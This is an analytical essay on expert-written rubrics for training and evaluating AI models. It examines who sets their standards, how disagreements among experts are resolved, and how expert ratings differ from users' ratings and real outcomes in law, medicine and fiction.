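A demonstration contains whatever skill shows in the finished work. If a lawyer's letter has the right tone, the model can learn from it without anyone defining the tone. It can't learn directly from what she considered and left out. A reasoning trace might supply some of this, but she has to put her thinking into words to write one, so it will have the same gaps as a rubric.

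*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence that one good answer can convey what a list of criteria would. Model judges that had a question's official answer were just as consistent without the marking criteria (ICC 0.888) as with them (0.880). This probably works less well for the tenant's question, which could have many quite different good answers.

Some knowledge is missing from rubrics only because nobody has written it down. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) describes teachers who mark with a more detailed private rubric than the one their students see. These teachers could state the extra criteria. Likewise, a lawyer who forgets a pitfall when writing a rubric may recognise it when she sees an answer that falls into it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies a similar idea during training. It starts with human-written rubrics and compares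 pairs of answers to find more criteria.

Explicit criteria can also capture much of a person's judgment. In the MultiPref dataset, raters compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. Pan and colleagues looked at 2,707 cases in which the criteria didn't conflict. A rater's own marks on the criteria favored the opposite answer from their overall choice only 0.6% of the time. With the average of the other three raters' marks instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. Most of the disagreement in these cases was therefore about how well the answers met each criterion, rather than about something the criteria left out.

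However, the raters may have picked a winner first and then marked the criteria to match. Similarly, the psychiatrists' marks for the severity and likelihood of a possible harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they formed one impression of the risk and used it for both.

Conflicts between criteria are a harder test. Pan and colleagues looked for weights that could explain up to four of each rater's earlier choices, and found them for 78 of 80 raters. But when they used these weights to predict verdicts on new cases, 16 of the 106 predictions they could check were wrong (15%). This suggests that people's trade-offs are harder to reproduce than their judgments where nothing conflicts. It doesn't prove that the rest of the judgment was tacit, because four choices are very few to learn from.

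### What developers do with disagreement

Training usually requires one label or score for each answer, so a developer has to resolve disagreements between experts. The simplest way is to take the majority's verdict, but the others will then consistently outvote an expert who has a different standard. If two of the three psychiatrists don't require a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, the stricter one's view disappears from the data.

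Averaging experts' scores gives each expert some influence, but it can produce a standard that none of them holds. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3. The model can't learn from that score that adding one sentence would satisfy the stricter psychiatrist.

A third expert can also settle the dispute, or the two experts can discuss it. This is the best remedy when somebody has misread the answer or the law, as happened with some of the research proposals in *TASTE*. PRBench and ProfBench both had a second expert review rubrics before use. But the finished rubric contains only the view that prevailed, and where both views were reasonable, the result may depend on who had the final say. Unless the developer keeps the earlier versions, later users won't know there was a dispute.

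Some developers may prefer to drop items that experts disagree on, which makes the data cleaner but removes the hardest cases. The psychiatrists' marks differed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, and least on answers about ADHD, with 0.46. A developer who kept only the items experts agreed on most closely would tend to lose examples about suicide before examples about ADHD, although mistakes about suicide are more dangerous.

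Jafari et al. and Lin et al. both recommend preserving the different views. A developer could keep a separate rubric for each view and reward answers that score well on all of them. An answer that suggests professional help and reminds the user that it comes from an AI would probably satisfy both psychiatrists who disagreed about limits. This takes more work than using one standard, since experts have to write several rubrics and a judge has to apply them all. It also can't help when the standards are incompatible, as the original criteria on caffeine for the breastfeeding mother were.

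## Whose standards the rubrics carry

If two lawyers write incompatible rubrics for the tenant's question, someone else often chooses which one to use. Several parties besides the expert influence a rubric before it becomes a reward, and outsiders can see only part of what each one does.

| Who decides | What they decide | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which fields to buy, whom the answers are for, and how far to follow experts when users want something else | General principles, but rarely the instructions to experts |
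| Vendor | Which professionals to hire and how to test them | Job advertisements and pay |
| Expert | The task, the criteria and often the weights | Very little, except in published tests |
| Reviewer | Which tasks and criteria survive | The finished rubric, if anyone publishes it, but seldom what changed |
| Judge model | Whether an answer meets a criterion | The model's name and instructions, in some research papers |

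### When readers and experts disagree

In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Foody, Mercor's chief executive, why the company was advertising for poets at $150 an hour. Foody answered that a model can apply what a good poet teaches it across billions of users. The model can also spread the poet's blind spots just as widely.

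Cowen then brought up studies in which people often preferred AI-written poems to human ones, although readers with "taste" thought them worse. Foody replied that Mercor generally thinks about what "power users" of AI products would like to see, which sometimes differs from what the top 1% of poetry experts would call good. He said it was up to the laboratories' researchers and product leaders to balance the two.

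This is probably an accurate account of who has the authority, since the laboratories are paying, so hiring poets doesn't put them in charge. Foody also said he would prefer people whose work attracts a lot of readers to poets who have spent a long time in school, so the choice of experts can favour popular taste before anyone writes a criterion. Power users may also have quite different preferences from someone who asks a chatbot for one poem in her life, to read at a funeral.

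Cowen, who reads mostly older poetry, also doesn't trust contemporary poets to set the standard. Because taste changes so much, he argued, it is peculiar to enshrine the taste of the present, and perhaps developers should do so only for arts that are now at their peak. Foody guessed that models would eventually learn the taste of every era and fit it to each user.

Cowen's doubt applies to professional manners, though hardly to legal deadlines, where the current rule is the right one. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken found that about 90% of the physicians he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to physicians at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Physicians in 1961 could have agreed closely on a rubric that favored withholding the diagnosis, which most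 physicians in the later survey would have rejected.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) sets out five general values for OpenAI's models: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. If the tenant asks for an answer in two lines, faithfulness to intent seems to favour two lines, even if the lawyer's rubric rewards five separate points. Professional standards are not one of the five values, though they could enter through harm minimisation or care. Outsiders would have to see OpenAI's training rubrics to know whether the rubrics follow these priorities.

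### How Mercor chose tasks and experts for APEX

Mercor has described one set of choices in unusual detail in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025). APEX is a test with 200 tasks from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care physician. Mercor also sells training data, which, like the test, consists of experts' tasks and rubrics.

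Foody told Cowen that Mercor starts by surveying hundreds of experts in each industry. For consulting, it asked former staff of McKinsey, Bain, BCG and other top firms what share of their time they spent on client meetings, online research, analysis and preparing documents. Experts then wrote prompts and rubrics to match. The paper describes a smaller exercise, in which the experts who joined the project listed the three to five most common tasks in their daily work. Mercor may have done both. Either way, the test is based on the way well-paid professionals spend their time, which Foody considers the best available proxy for what customers will pay for.

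Surveying how professionals spend their working time is a reasonable way to measure commercial value, and it excludes exam puzzles that nobody faces at work. But it also misses needs that people don't pay professionals to meet. A tenant who is owed $900 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, especially one at a large firm, so her question takes up almost none of the time the survey measures.

Mercor hired 76 experts with an average of 7.25 years' experience. The 20 lawyers had worked at firms including Latham & Watkins, Skadden and Cravath, and had degrees from Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other leading American law schools. The physicians had worked at hospitals such as Mount Sinai. Mercor interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then gave the best a paid test of one to two hours in writing prompts and rubrics, the skill the work required, which a professional licence doesn't test.

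The paper describes Mercor's experts by employer, school and experience. Ouyang and colleagues also gave the ages and nationalities of InstructGPT's labelers, many of whom were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The two projects had different aims, so the comparison is only rough, but a developer that replaces such labelers with experts like Mercor's gains legal and medical knowledge and probably loses some variety of background. Recruiting experts from more countries can reduce that loss, and HealthBench's physicians came from 60.

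*How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that companies don't want to hand over data that would help automate their own business, so the laboratories hire contractors who used to work at those companies and know how the work is done. This gives vendors a reason to look for former employees of leading firms. A model can therefore learn a law firm's habits without the firm's consent.

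The tasks don't fully represent ordinary work, even though they were based on a survey of it. Mercor recruited physicians with experience in primary care, but they concentrated on high-impact situations, and their tasks lean towards emergency departments. Fennelly and colleagues leave outpatient care, which is most of a primary care physician's job, to future versions. The legal tasks include little on wills and trusts, which matter a great deal to private clients.

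### Law, custom and opinion in one rubric

The main text of the APEX paper shows the first eight of 22 criteria in a rubric for a legal task that is not in the test. The client is the spouse and sole heir of a musician who made three albums before she died in 2007, and the main question in the rubric is who first owned the copyright in the recordings.

Some rubric criteria restate rules from the American Copyright Act, such as the rule that the person who creates a work is its author unless it was "made for hire", in which case the author is the employer or whoever commissioned it. Congress wrote these rules and anyone can look them up, so the lawyer contributes only the judgment that they are relevant.

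Another criterion requires the answer to take the form of a legal memorandum. This requirement comes from the custom of law firms, where junior lawyers write memoranda for senior ones, and not from the Copyright Act. The form may not suit a widower who only wants to know whether the albums belong to him. A third criterion sets a limit of 1,500 words, which could be another custom, an instruction in the request, or this lawyer's own preference.

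The seventh criterion is partly an opinion, though it reads as a statement of law. It requires an answer to conclude that the albums are not works made for hire, because sound recordings are not among the nine categories of commissioned work that the Act allows. But those categories include compilations and contributions to collective works, and record companies have long argued that an album is one or the other. American courts have not settled the point. An answer that called the outcome uncertain could therefore fail both this criterion and the next, which requires concluding that the musician was the first owner, while an answer that never mentioned the dispute could pass both. The lawyer may well be right about the law, but a client about to challenge a record company would want to know that the company will dispute this conclusion.

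An outsider can check a published norm against its text. Checking a custom would mean asking people at several firms, and checking an opinion would mean finding out what other lawyers think. All three appear in the rubric as plain statements about the answer. They also count equally, because APEX scores an answer by the percentage of criteria it passes, so a criterion about the memorandum format counts as much as one about who owns the albums.

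Foody told Cowen that in many areas of law the right approach exists mainly in experts' heads. This is a strong reason to hire lawyers instead of giving a model the statutes. But it also makes the lawyers' criteria hardest for outsiders to check in the areas where lawyers add the most, because less is written down there.

The mixture varies by field. APEX's medical rubrics average 36 criteria and its banking rubrics 20. Fennelly and colleagues think this is because physicians specify outcomes very precisely and often cite guidelines and regulations. The organisations that publish those guidelines can therefore influence the rubrics without being consulted. This gives some protection against one physician's quirks, which is why critics of HealthBench wanted to link criteria to guidelines.

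Experts could also say where each criterion comes from. Fennelly and colleagues suggest tagging criteria by importance and by the skill they test. If experts also tagged each criterion as "law", "custom" or "my judgment", a second lawyer would know which ones to question, and a developer could weight each kind differently.

### The reviewer's and the judge's share

Contributors to APEX started 300 prompts, and reviewers approved 200. Reviewers could drop a prompt or require specific changes, and after a prompt was accepted, its rubric went through review too. Mercor promoted reviewers from among the contributors who performed exceptionally well and best understood what the task required. This should make the rubrics more consistent, but it also means that people chosen for meeting Mercor's standard judge everyone else's work. Mercor's own language-model tools also gave the experts immediate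 feedback as they wrote, so models had some influence on the human standard.

Medicine produced the most disagreement between contributors and reviewers, and the clinical reviewers were the least tolerant of ambiguity. Every criterion also had to be clearly pass-or-fail. Both standards favour questions with definite answers. Fennelly and colleagues say they still need to cover "gray-area" decisions, such as prescribing a drug for a use that regulators haven't approved. A model trained on rubrics selected this way could treat medicine as more settled than physicians do.

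Three language models then marked the answers, with each verdict decided by majority vote. All three agreed on 81% of the verdicts. Compared with the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores about 6 percentage points higher and Claude Sonnet 4 gave scores nearly 6 points lower. A developer that used only one of them would apply the same professional standard more leniently or more strictly, without any lawyer or physician having decided how strict it should be.

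The panel agreed with experts' own marks on 94.5% of criteria in consulting but only 84.3% in law. Nobody reviewed the experts' marks, so some of the disagreements are probably the experts' mistakes. In training, though, the judges' reading of the criteria determines the score.

### Occupations, countries and clients

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows which jobs have any public standard of this kind. Mercor took 29 tests of AI models and had a language model match their prompts to the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Only 924 tasks (5%) have at least five matching prompts, and 208 occupations (23%) include at least one such task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

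| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Tests are more likely to cover the tasks of occupations with higher total pay. They cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect those two jobs about as much. A clerk probably knows better than a partner at a large firm why a court sends back a tenant's form.

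Mercor calls the figures provisional. It limited the number of tests per job family and left out any that the best models have nearly mastered. It also excluded tests in which a model only answers questions or gives advice, such as HealthBench, so the low figure for healthcare understates how much physicians have written. Mercor also has a reason to point out gaps, because it sells the kind of work that would fill them. Still, the pattern fits what Huang and Wang reported about laboratories choosing fields by economic value.

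The map covers tests, not training data, and a developer could have bought thousands of court clerks' rubrics without telling anyone. But tests also influence training. Foody told Cowen that once researchers have a good test, they improve their models on it remarkably fast. Researchers are likely to put less effort into improving models at work that nobody tests.

Counting occupations also hides differences between clients. The Department of Labor lists preparing and reviewing "wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases, and contracts" as one of lawyers' tasks. Five prompts about merger contracts would be enough to mark that task as covered, even if none involved a will or lease. Experts who worked on APEX recommended distinguishing between in-house and outside lawyers, and between the opposing parties to a matter. For the deposit question, a landlord's lawyer might give points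 for listing every deduction the law permits, while a tenant's lawyer might give them for explaining how to contest a deduction, and both rubrics could be legally correct.

An expert's authority is also limited by country and language. A lawyer from a leading American firm is a good source on American law but has no special authority on a lease in Lagos. Fennelly and colleagues caution that the clinical value of an answer depends on local standards of care, and the Japanese version of HealthBench showed how much rewriting this can require. OpenAI's network of physicians covers 49 languages, so developers can recruit widely if they choose to. It is harder to tell from outside whether they do the same for law, where the rules differ by jurisdiction.

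### Sales to Chinese developers

Standards written for one country can also reach models made in another. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises two investigations, by Forbes and by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. This is a second-hand estimate from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all data labelling, not just experts' rubrics.

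A November 2026 ChinaTalk investigation linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, to Chinese laboratories, though the strength of the evidence varied by vendor. According to data ChinaTalk reviewed, Mercor sold Alibaba simulated environments for training models in software engineering. Mercor, which The Information reports is seeking Chinese customers, may therefore already have at least one.

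The founders of two rivals, Scale AI and Micro1, criticised Mercor over the sales, and Foody denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026), Ibrahim Dagher argues on grounds of national advantage that the US government should restrict sales of made-to-order training data, including experts' reasoning traces, but exempt datasets that are open to the general public.

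Whether such sales also export professional standards depends on what the vendors sold. Software passes or fails its tests in the same way in Hangzhou and San Francisco, so the environments ChinaTalk describes probably carry little that is specifically American. Advice on divorce or blood pressure would carry much more. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says that Tencent was looking for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, and at least finance has rules that vary by country. Forbes also described standardised datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers, which makes criteria written for one country more likely to end up in a model meant for another.

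Chinese developers recruit at home as well. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task to show a model how they would, for example, draft legal advice or write a judgment. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to play a larger part in data annotation. The government thus supports the practice, but its call doesn't settle which lawyers should write the criteria or whose interests they should consider.

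### Competence without a mandate

If lawyers don't decide what a good answer to the tenant looks like, crowd workers, the developer's engineers or another language model will, and any of them is more likely than a lawyer to get the deadline wrong. A lawyer's view is also seldom purely personal, because she learned her trade from people who criticise one another's work in courts and journals. A regulator oversees her ordinary practice, but it is doubtful how far that oversight extends to a rubric, since the tenant who eventually reads the model's answer was never her client.

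Rubrics are also easier to inspect than comparisons. A copyright lawyer could find the disputed criterion in the musician's case within minutes. If the same opinion had entered a reward model through a thousand choices between pairs of answers, she might never have found it. But this helps the public only if outsiders are allowed to read the rubric.

Mercor has good reason to keep the 200 APEX tasks secret, since a developer could otherwise train on them, even by accident, and make the scores meaningless. But it released all 480 tasks of a later test of bankers', consultants' and corporate lawyers' work, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), together with the rubrics and reference outputs. Any lawyer can now read what Mercor's lawyers required, though future models may be trained on the answers.

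Developers keep training rubrics secret because of competition, not because they need to protect a test. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes specialised data as a moat that protects the leading American laboratories, and a developer that has paid millions of dollars for criteria has little wish to share them with rivals. That is a fair commercial reason, but the secrecy prevents people who rely on the models' answers from seeing the standards behind them.

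Published test scores are only a partial substitute for other professionals' endorsement of a rubric's standards. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model, which then completed 27% of a separate 480-task test at the first attempt, up from 16%. The test appears to be Mercor's own APEX-Agents. If so, the gain shows that the model learned Mercor's standard, but not whether other professionals would endorse it.

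Another question is who gave these experts the authority to set standards. A licence allows a lawyer to advise clients, but not to speak for her profession, let alone for tenants. A bar association issues guidance under its own name, and its members can object. A rubric's author is usually bound to secrecy, so she can't easily ask colleagues whether they agree with her. People who dislike the results can switch to another chatbot, but they can't tell whether its maker used the same experts.

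The objection that nobody elected the experts who write rubrics is stronger for some criteria than for others. When a criterion restates the law on deposits, it matters little who wrote it, because a legislature made the rule. It matters more when the criterion reflects custom or opinion, such as whether to encourage a tenant to sue. Legal textbook writers are also unelected, and their opinions influence generations of lawyers, but their names are on the cover, rival books disagree with them, and any reader can look up what they wrote.

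A developer could do something similar by publishing its criteria for common questions, with the profession and country of the people who wrote them, and keeping its stumpers private. It wouldn't give up much, because the common questions are the ones tenants would mostly care about, and rivals would probably pay far more for the stumpers.

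## Where experts' ratings, users' ratings and outcomes differ

If a developer published its rubric for the deposit question, other lawyers could check it, but they couldn't tell from it whether tenants like the answers it rewards or whether those answers help anyone get a deposit back. Lawyers' ratings, tenants' ratings and results can differ for at least three reasons. A tenant may miss an error, such as a wrong deadline. She may have different aims from the lawyer, and want a letter she can send tonight more than a full account of the law. Or both may like an answer that she can't use, because she left an important fact out of her question or doesn't know what to do first. Additional expert raters would catch the wrong deadline, but they might never find out that tenants can't use the answer.

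### Errors that users don't notice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked and doctors had answered on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

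| Who wrote the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That sounds careful, and a reader who doesn't know the condition has no reason to doubt it.

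This is good evidence that users miss errors, but "low accuracy" makes the answers sound worse than they were. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" ended up in the low group. The physicians also knew that GPT-3 had written the answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no reliable difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. So the first physicians' expectations may partly explain why they saw some faults that the public overlooked.

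Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a similar test with legal advice. They had ChatGPT-4o and three British lawyers answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. People in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Fifty people who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. ChatGPT again scored higher with 78 new participants, at 7.08 to the lawyers' 6.82. Another 50 people, who knew the source, showed no clear preference.

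Because no lawyer graded ChatGPT's advice, these experiments don't measure how many errors people missed. But at least one of the published examples contains an error that matters. A homeowner wrote that the council had rejected the colour and material of a new fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and consulting a professional. The lawyer's answer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice could have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

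The public's preference is easier to defend in another example. A landlord had told a tenant she could keep a dog, then threatened to evict her under a "no pets" clause. The lawyer discussed whether a conversation can change a lease and cited a Supreme Court ruling, but didn't say what the tenant should do. ChatGPT was vaguer about the law, but it told her she would need evidence of the promise and named a housing charity. The average ratings reported by Schneiders and colleagues combine cases like these, so they probably reflect both missed errors and different aims.

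The same uncertainty affects the ratings in *LawCompass* (2026), which describes an AI tool for legal research. Users without a legal background rated the trustworthiness of its evidence at 4.5 out of 5, and users with one rated it at 3.8. The ratings alone don't show whether the legally trained users noticed weak evidence or simply expected more.

### What users want from an answer

For *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) selected 59 patient messages from Stanford's health records. Six clinicians rated the quality and empathy of AI-written replies and of the replies clinicians had originally sent. Thirty members of the public then rated their satisfaction with the clinicians' replies and with those of the best AI system. Their average satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'.

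The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' averaged 254, which is two or three sentences. People were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when they were longer, but length had no clear effect on satisfaction with the AI's replies. This suggests that people dislike very short replies rather than always wanting more text.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that the public's satisfaction didn't necessarily match the clinicians' ratings. The public was most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, while the clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest. But the public's average satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error. The study is therefore much better evidence about short replies than about disagreement between the public and clinicians.

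A larger survey, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that people prefer longer replies. Its 1,455 respondents, nearly all current or past patients of Duke University's health system, rated replies from physicians and from GPT-3.5 to messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. GPT-3.5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and they scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for making people feel cared for.

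Cavalier and colleagues also varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written the reply, regardless of who really had. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when people believed it was an AI. The effect is small, but it means that patients care about something that isn't in the text, which a rubric for judging the text can't measure.

Clinicians who start their own replies from such drafts seem less enthusiastic. Some of the physicians surveyed for *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* disliked the "overly nice" tone, although one said it made them feel better about sending the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a pilot in which 162 staff used an average of 20% of the drafts, and their complaints included tone, relevance and accuracy. *A scoping review of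 studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts.

A long reply may reassure the patient who receives it, but it takes the clinician who signs it longer to check. This difference in aims partly explains why these clinicians made little use of the drafts. The complaints about accuracy are a separate issue, because patients might not notice those faults.

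Clinicians' preferences can differ from users' even when the clinicians don't find the text they prefer more accurate. In Tvrda, Burton and colleagues' *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence* (2026), 20 stroke clinicians, 20 stroke researchers and 20 stroke survivors or carers compared ChatGPT-4o's answers with text from British charities' websites, without knowing the source. The clinicians chose ChatGPT's answer 34% of the time, the survivors and carers 49%, and the researchers 54%. The clinicians rated 33% of ChatGPT's answers and 40% of the charities' texts as completely accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the charities' texts more empathetic and easier to understand, whereas the survivors' ratings of the two didn't differ.

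The survivors gave specific reasons. One man whose memory had suffered found paragraphs hard to follow. Survivors thought lists suited general information about stroke but were too rigid for advice on recovery. One woman said that a text recommending support groups should have mentioned how hard it is to go to one. A clinician could easily turn that into a criterion but might not think of it without hearing it from a survivor.

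People who take legal problems to chatbots also want things that a lawyer might leave out of a rubric. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and academic researchers. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 had asked a chatbot about it, and 77 shared their conversations, which covered subjects including tenancy deposits.

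Many users wanted the chatbot to write or improve a letter. The lawyer's rubric for the deposit question gives points for telling the tenant to write to the landlord, but none for drafting the letter. One user wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff, and another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Some said they were frightened and wanted reassurance. JUSTICE warns that training chatbots to be friendly and validating may make them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. A developer that trained its chatbot to reassure users could therefore expose them to more errors that they don't notice. The researchers have not yet studied how good the chatbots' replies were or what happened to the people who followed them.

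### Trained and general readers of fiction

Literature contains few factual errors for readers to miss, so differences between experts' and the public's ratings are more likely to come from taste. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that people without expertise in poetry rated ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of famous poets above the poets' own work. They suggested that people preferred the imitations because they were easier to understand. They didn't have experts rate the same poems, so their experiment couldn't measure how experts' ratings differ from the public's.

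Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and writers with postgraduate training each write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the same human and AI passages without knowing which was which. At first the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had only instructions and examples. The researchers then trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

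They report their results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time. The table gives percentages for all the comparisons; those for the models that had only instructions were calculated from the odds ratios.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
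|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Trained on the author's books: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on the author's books: better written | 58% | 70% |

Before the extra training, the trained readers and the general readers were 30 percentage points apart on writing quality and disagreed about whether the AI wrote better. Afterwards they were 12 points apart and both preferred the AI. The trained readers had disliked signs of machine writing, such as clichés, which the general readers didn't seem to mind. Training on the authors' books removed many of these signs. An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages as machine-written, but 3% of the later ones.

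This looks mostly like a difference in aims, since a cliché isn't an error in the way that a wrong deadline is. But the aims were compatible, because general readers liked the passages without the clichés even more than the earlier ones. A developer that followed general readers' preferences from the start would have had no reason to remove the clichés, and would have missed an improvement that both groups wanted.

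The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the earlier passages (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers). An average of their choices is therefore a poor predictor of what any one of them would like.

Experts may value some things that are not in the text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews in which trained writers learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many then argued that the worth of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. They may be right, but training a model on text alone could not meet that standard.

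### Good answers that people can't use

A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues is the best-known evidence that a model's knowledge may not help the person using it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios when researchers tested them alone. Of the 1,298 members of the public who took part, those using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and their users did no better than a control group without AI.

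The 60-point drop is partly due to differences between the two tests. The models working alone received a complete written case, while people using a chatbot had to decide which details to mention and then recognise the right suggestion in the reply. The comparison with the control group is a fairer measure of whether the chatbots helped, and it showed no benefit. The trial used older models and people working through scenarios, who may have tried less hard than people who were ill. Still, it shows that a physician's approval of a model's answers to complete cases is poor evidence of how well the model will help the public.

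*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models had the knowledge to ask for the missing facts but that training had not given them an objective to do so. A rubric can supply that objective by giving credit for such questions. The lawyer's rubric gives credit for asking where the tenant lives, and the physician's for asking how long the chest tightness lasts.

Newer models still don't always ask questions before giving advice. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested three of them, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four invented patients. One patient wrote only that they were throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. All three models gave home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of an emergency. Across all four patients, 9 of the 12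 first replies gave home-care advice.

A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this from nine replies to none. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The researchers chose a few cases to illustrate the problem and ran each only once per model, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

They also sent the vomiting message to ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 Instant. The reply listed possible causes, recommended sips of fluid and bland food, and described signs that call for urgent care. A question about major medical conditions came only at the end. A physician reading the whole reply might well rate it highly, and OpenAI's panel of physicians rated this model's answers above those written by other physicians. But someone who is vomiting could easily stop reading at the advice about bland food, before the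 warning signs and the question. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a long reply to a dizzy user ends with the question the user most needs to answer.

Advice can also be wrong however carefully someone reads it. *CARE-Bench* cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the test. A physician can recognise wrong advice by reading it, but can't tell that way whether a sick person will read all of it.

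### What happens after the advice

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how patients' use of a chatbot affected their treatment. Across more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, the researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

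Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used it, so the effect on those who did was probably about five times as large. Most of the change came from physicians who were open to patients' input.

A physician grading the chatbot's replies might have approved of every warning, since each one is reasonable by itself. The grades wouldn't have shown that the replies together would move patients away from medicines and towards tests. It is unclear whether this was good for the patients. Some of the prescriptions were probably unnecessary, and Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed.

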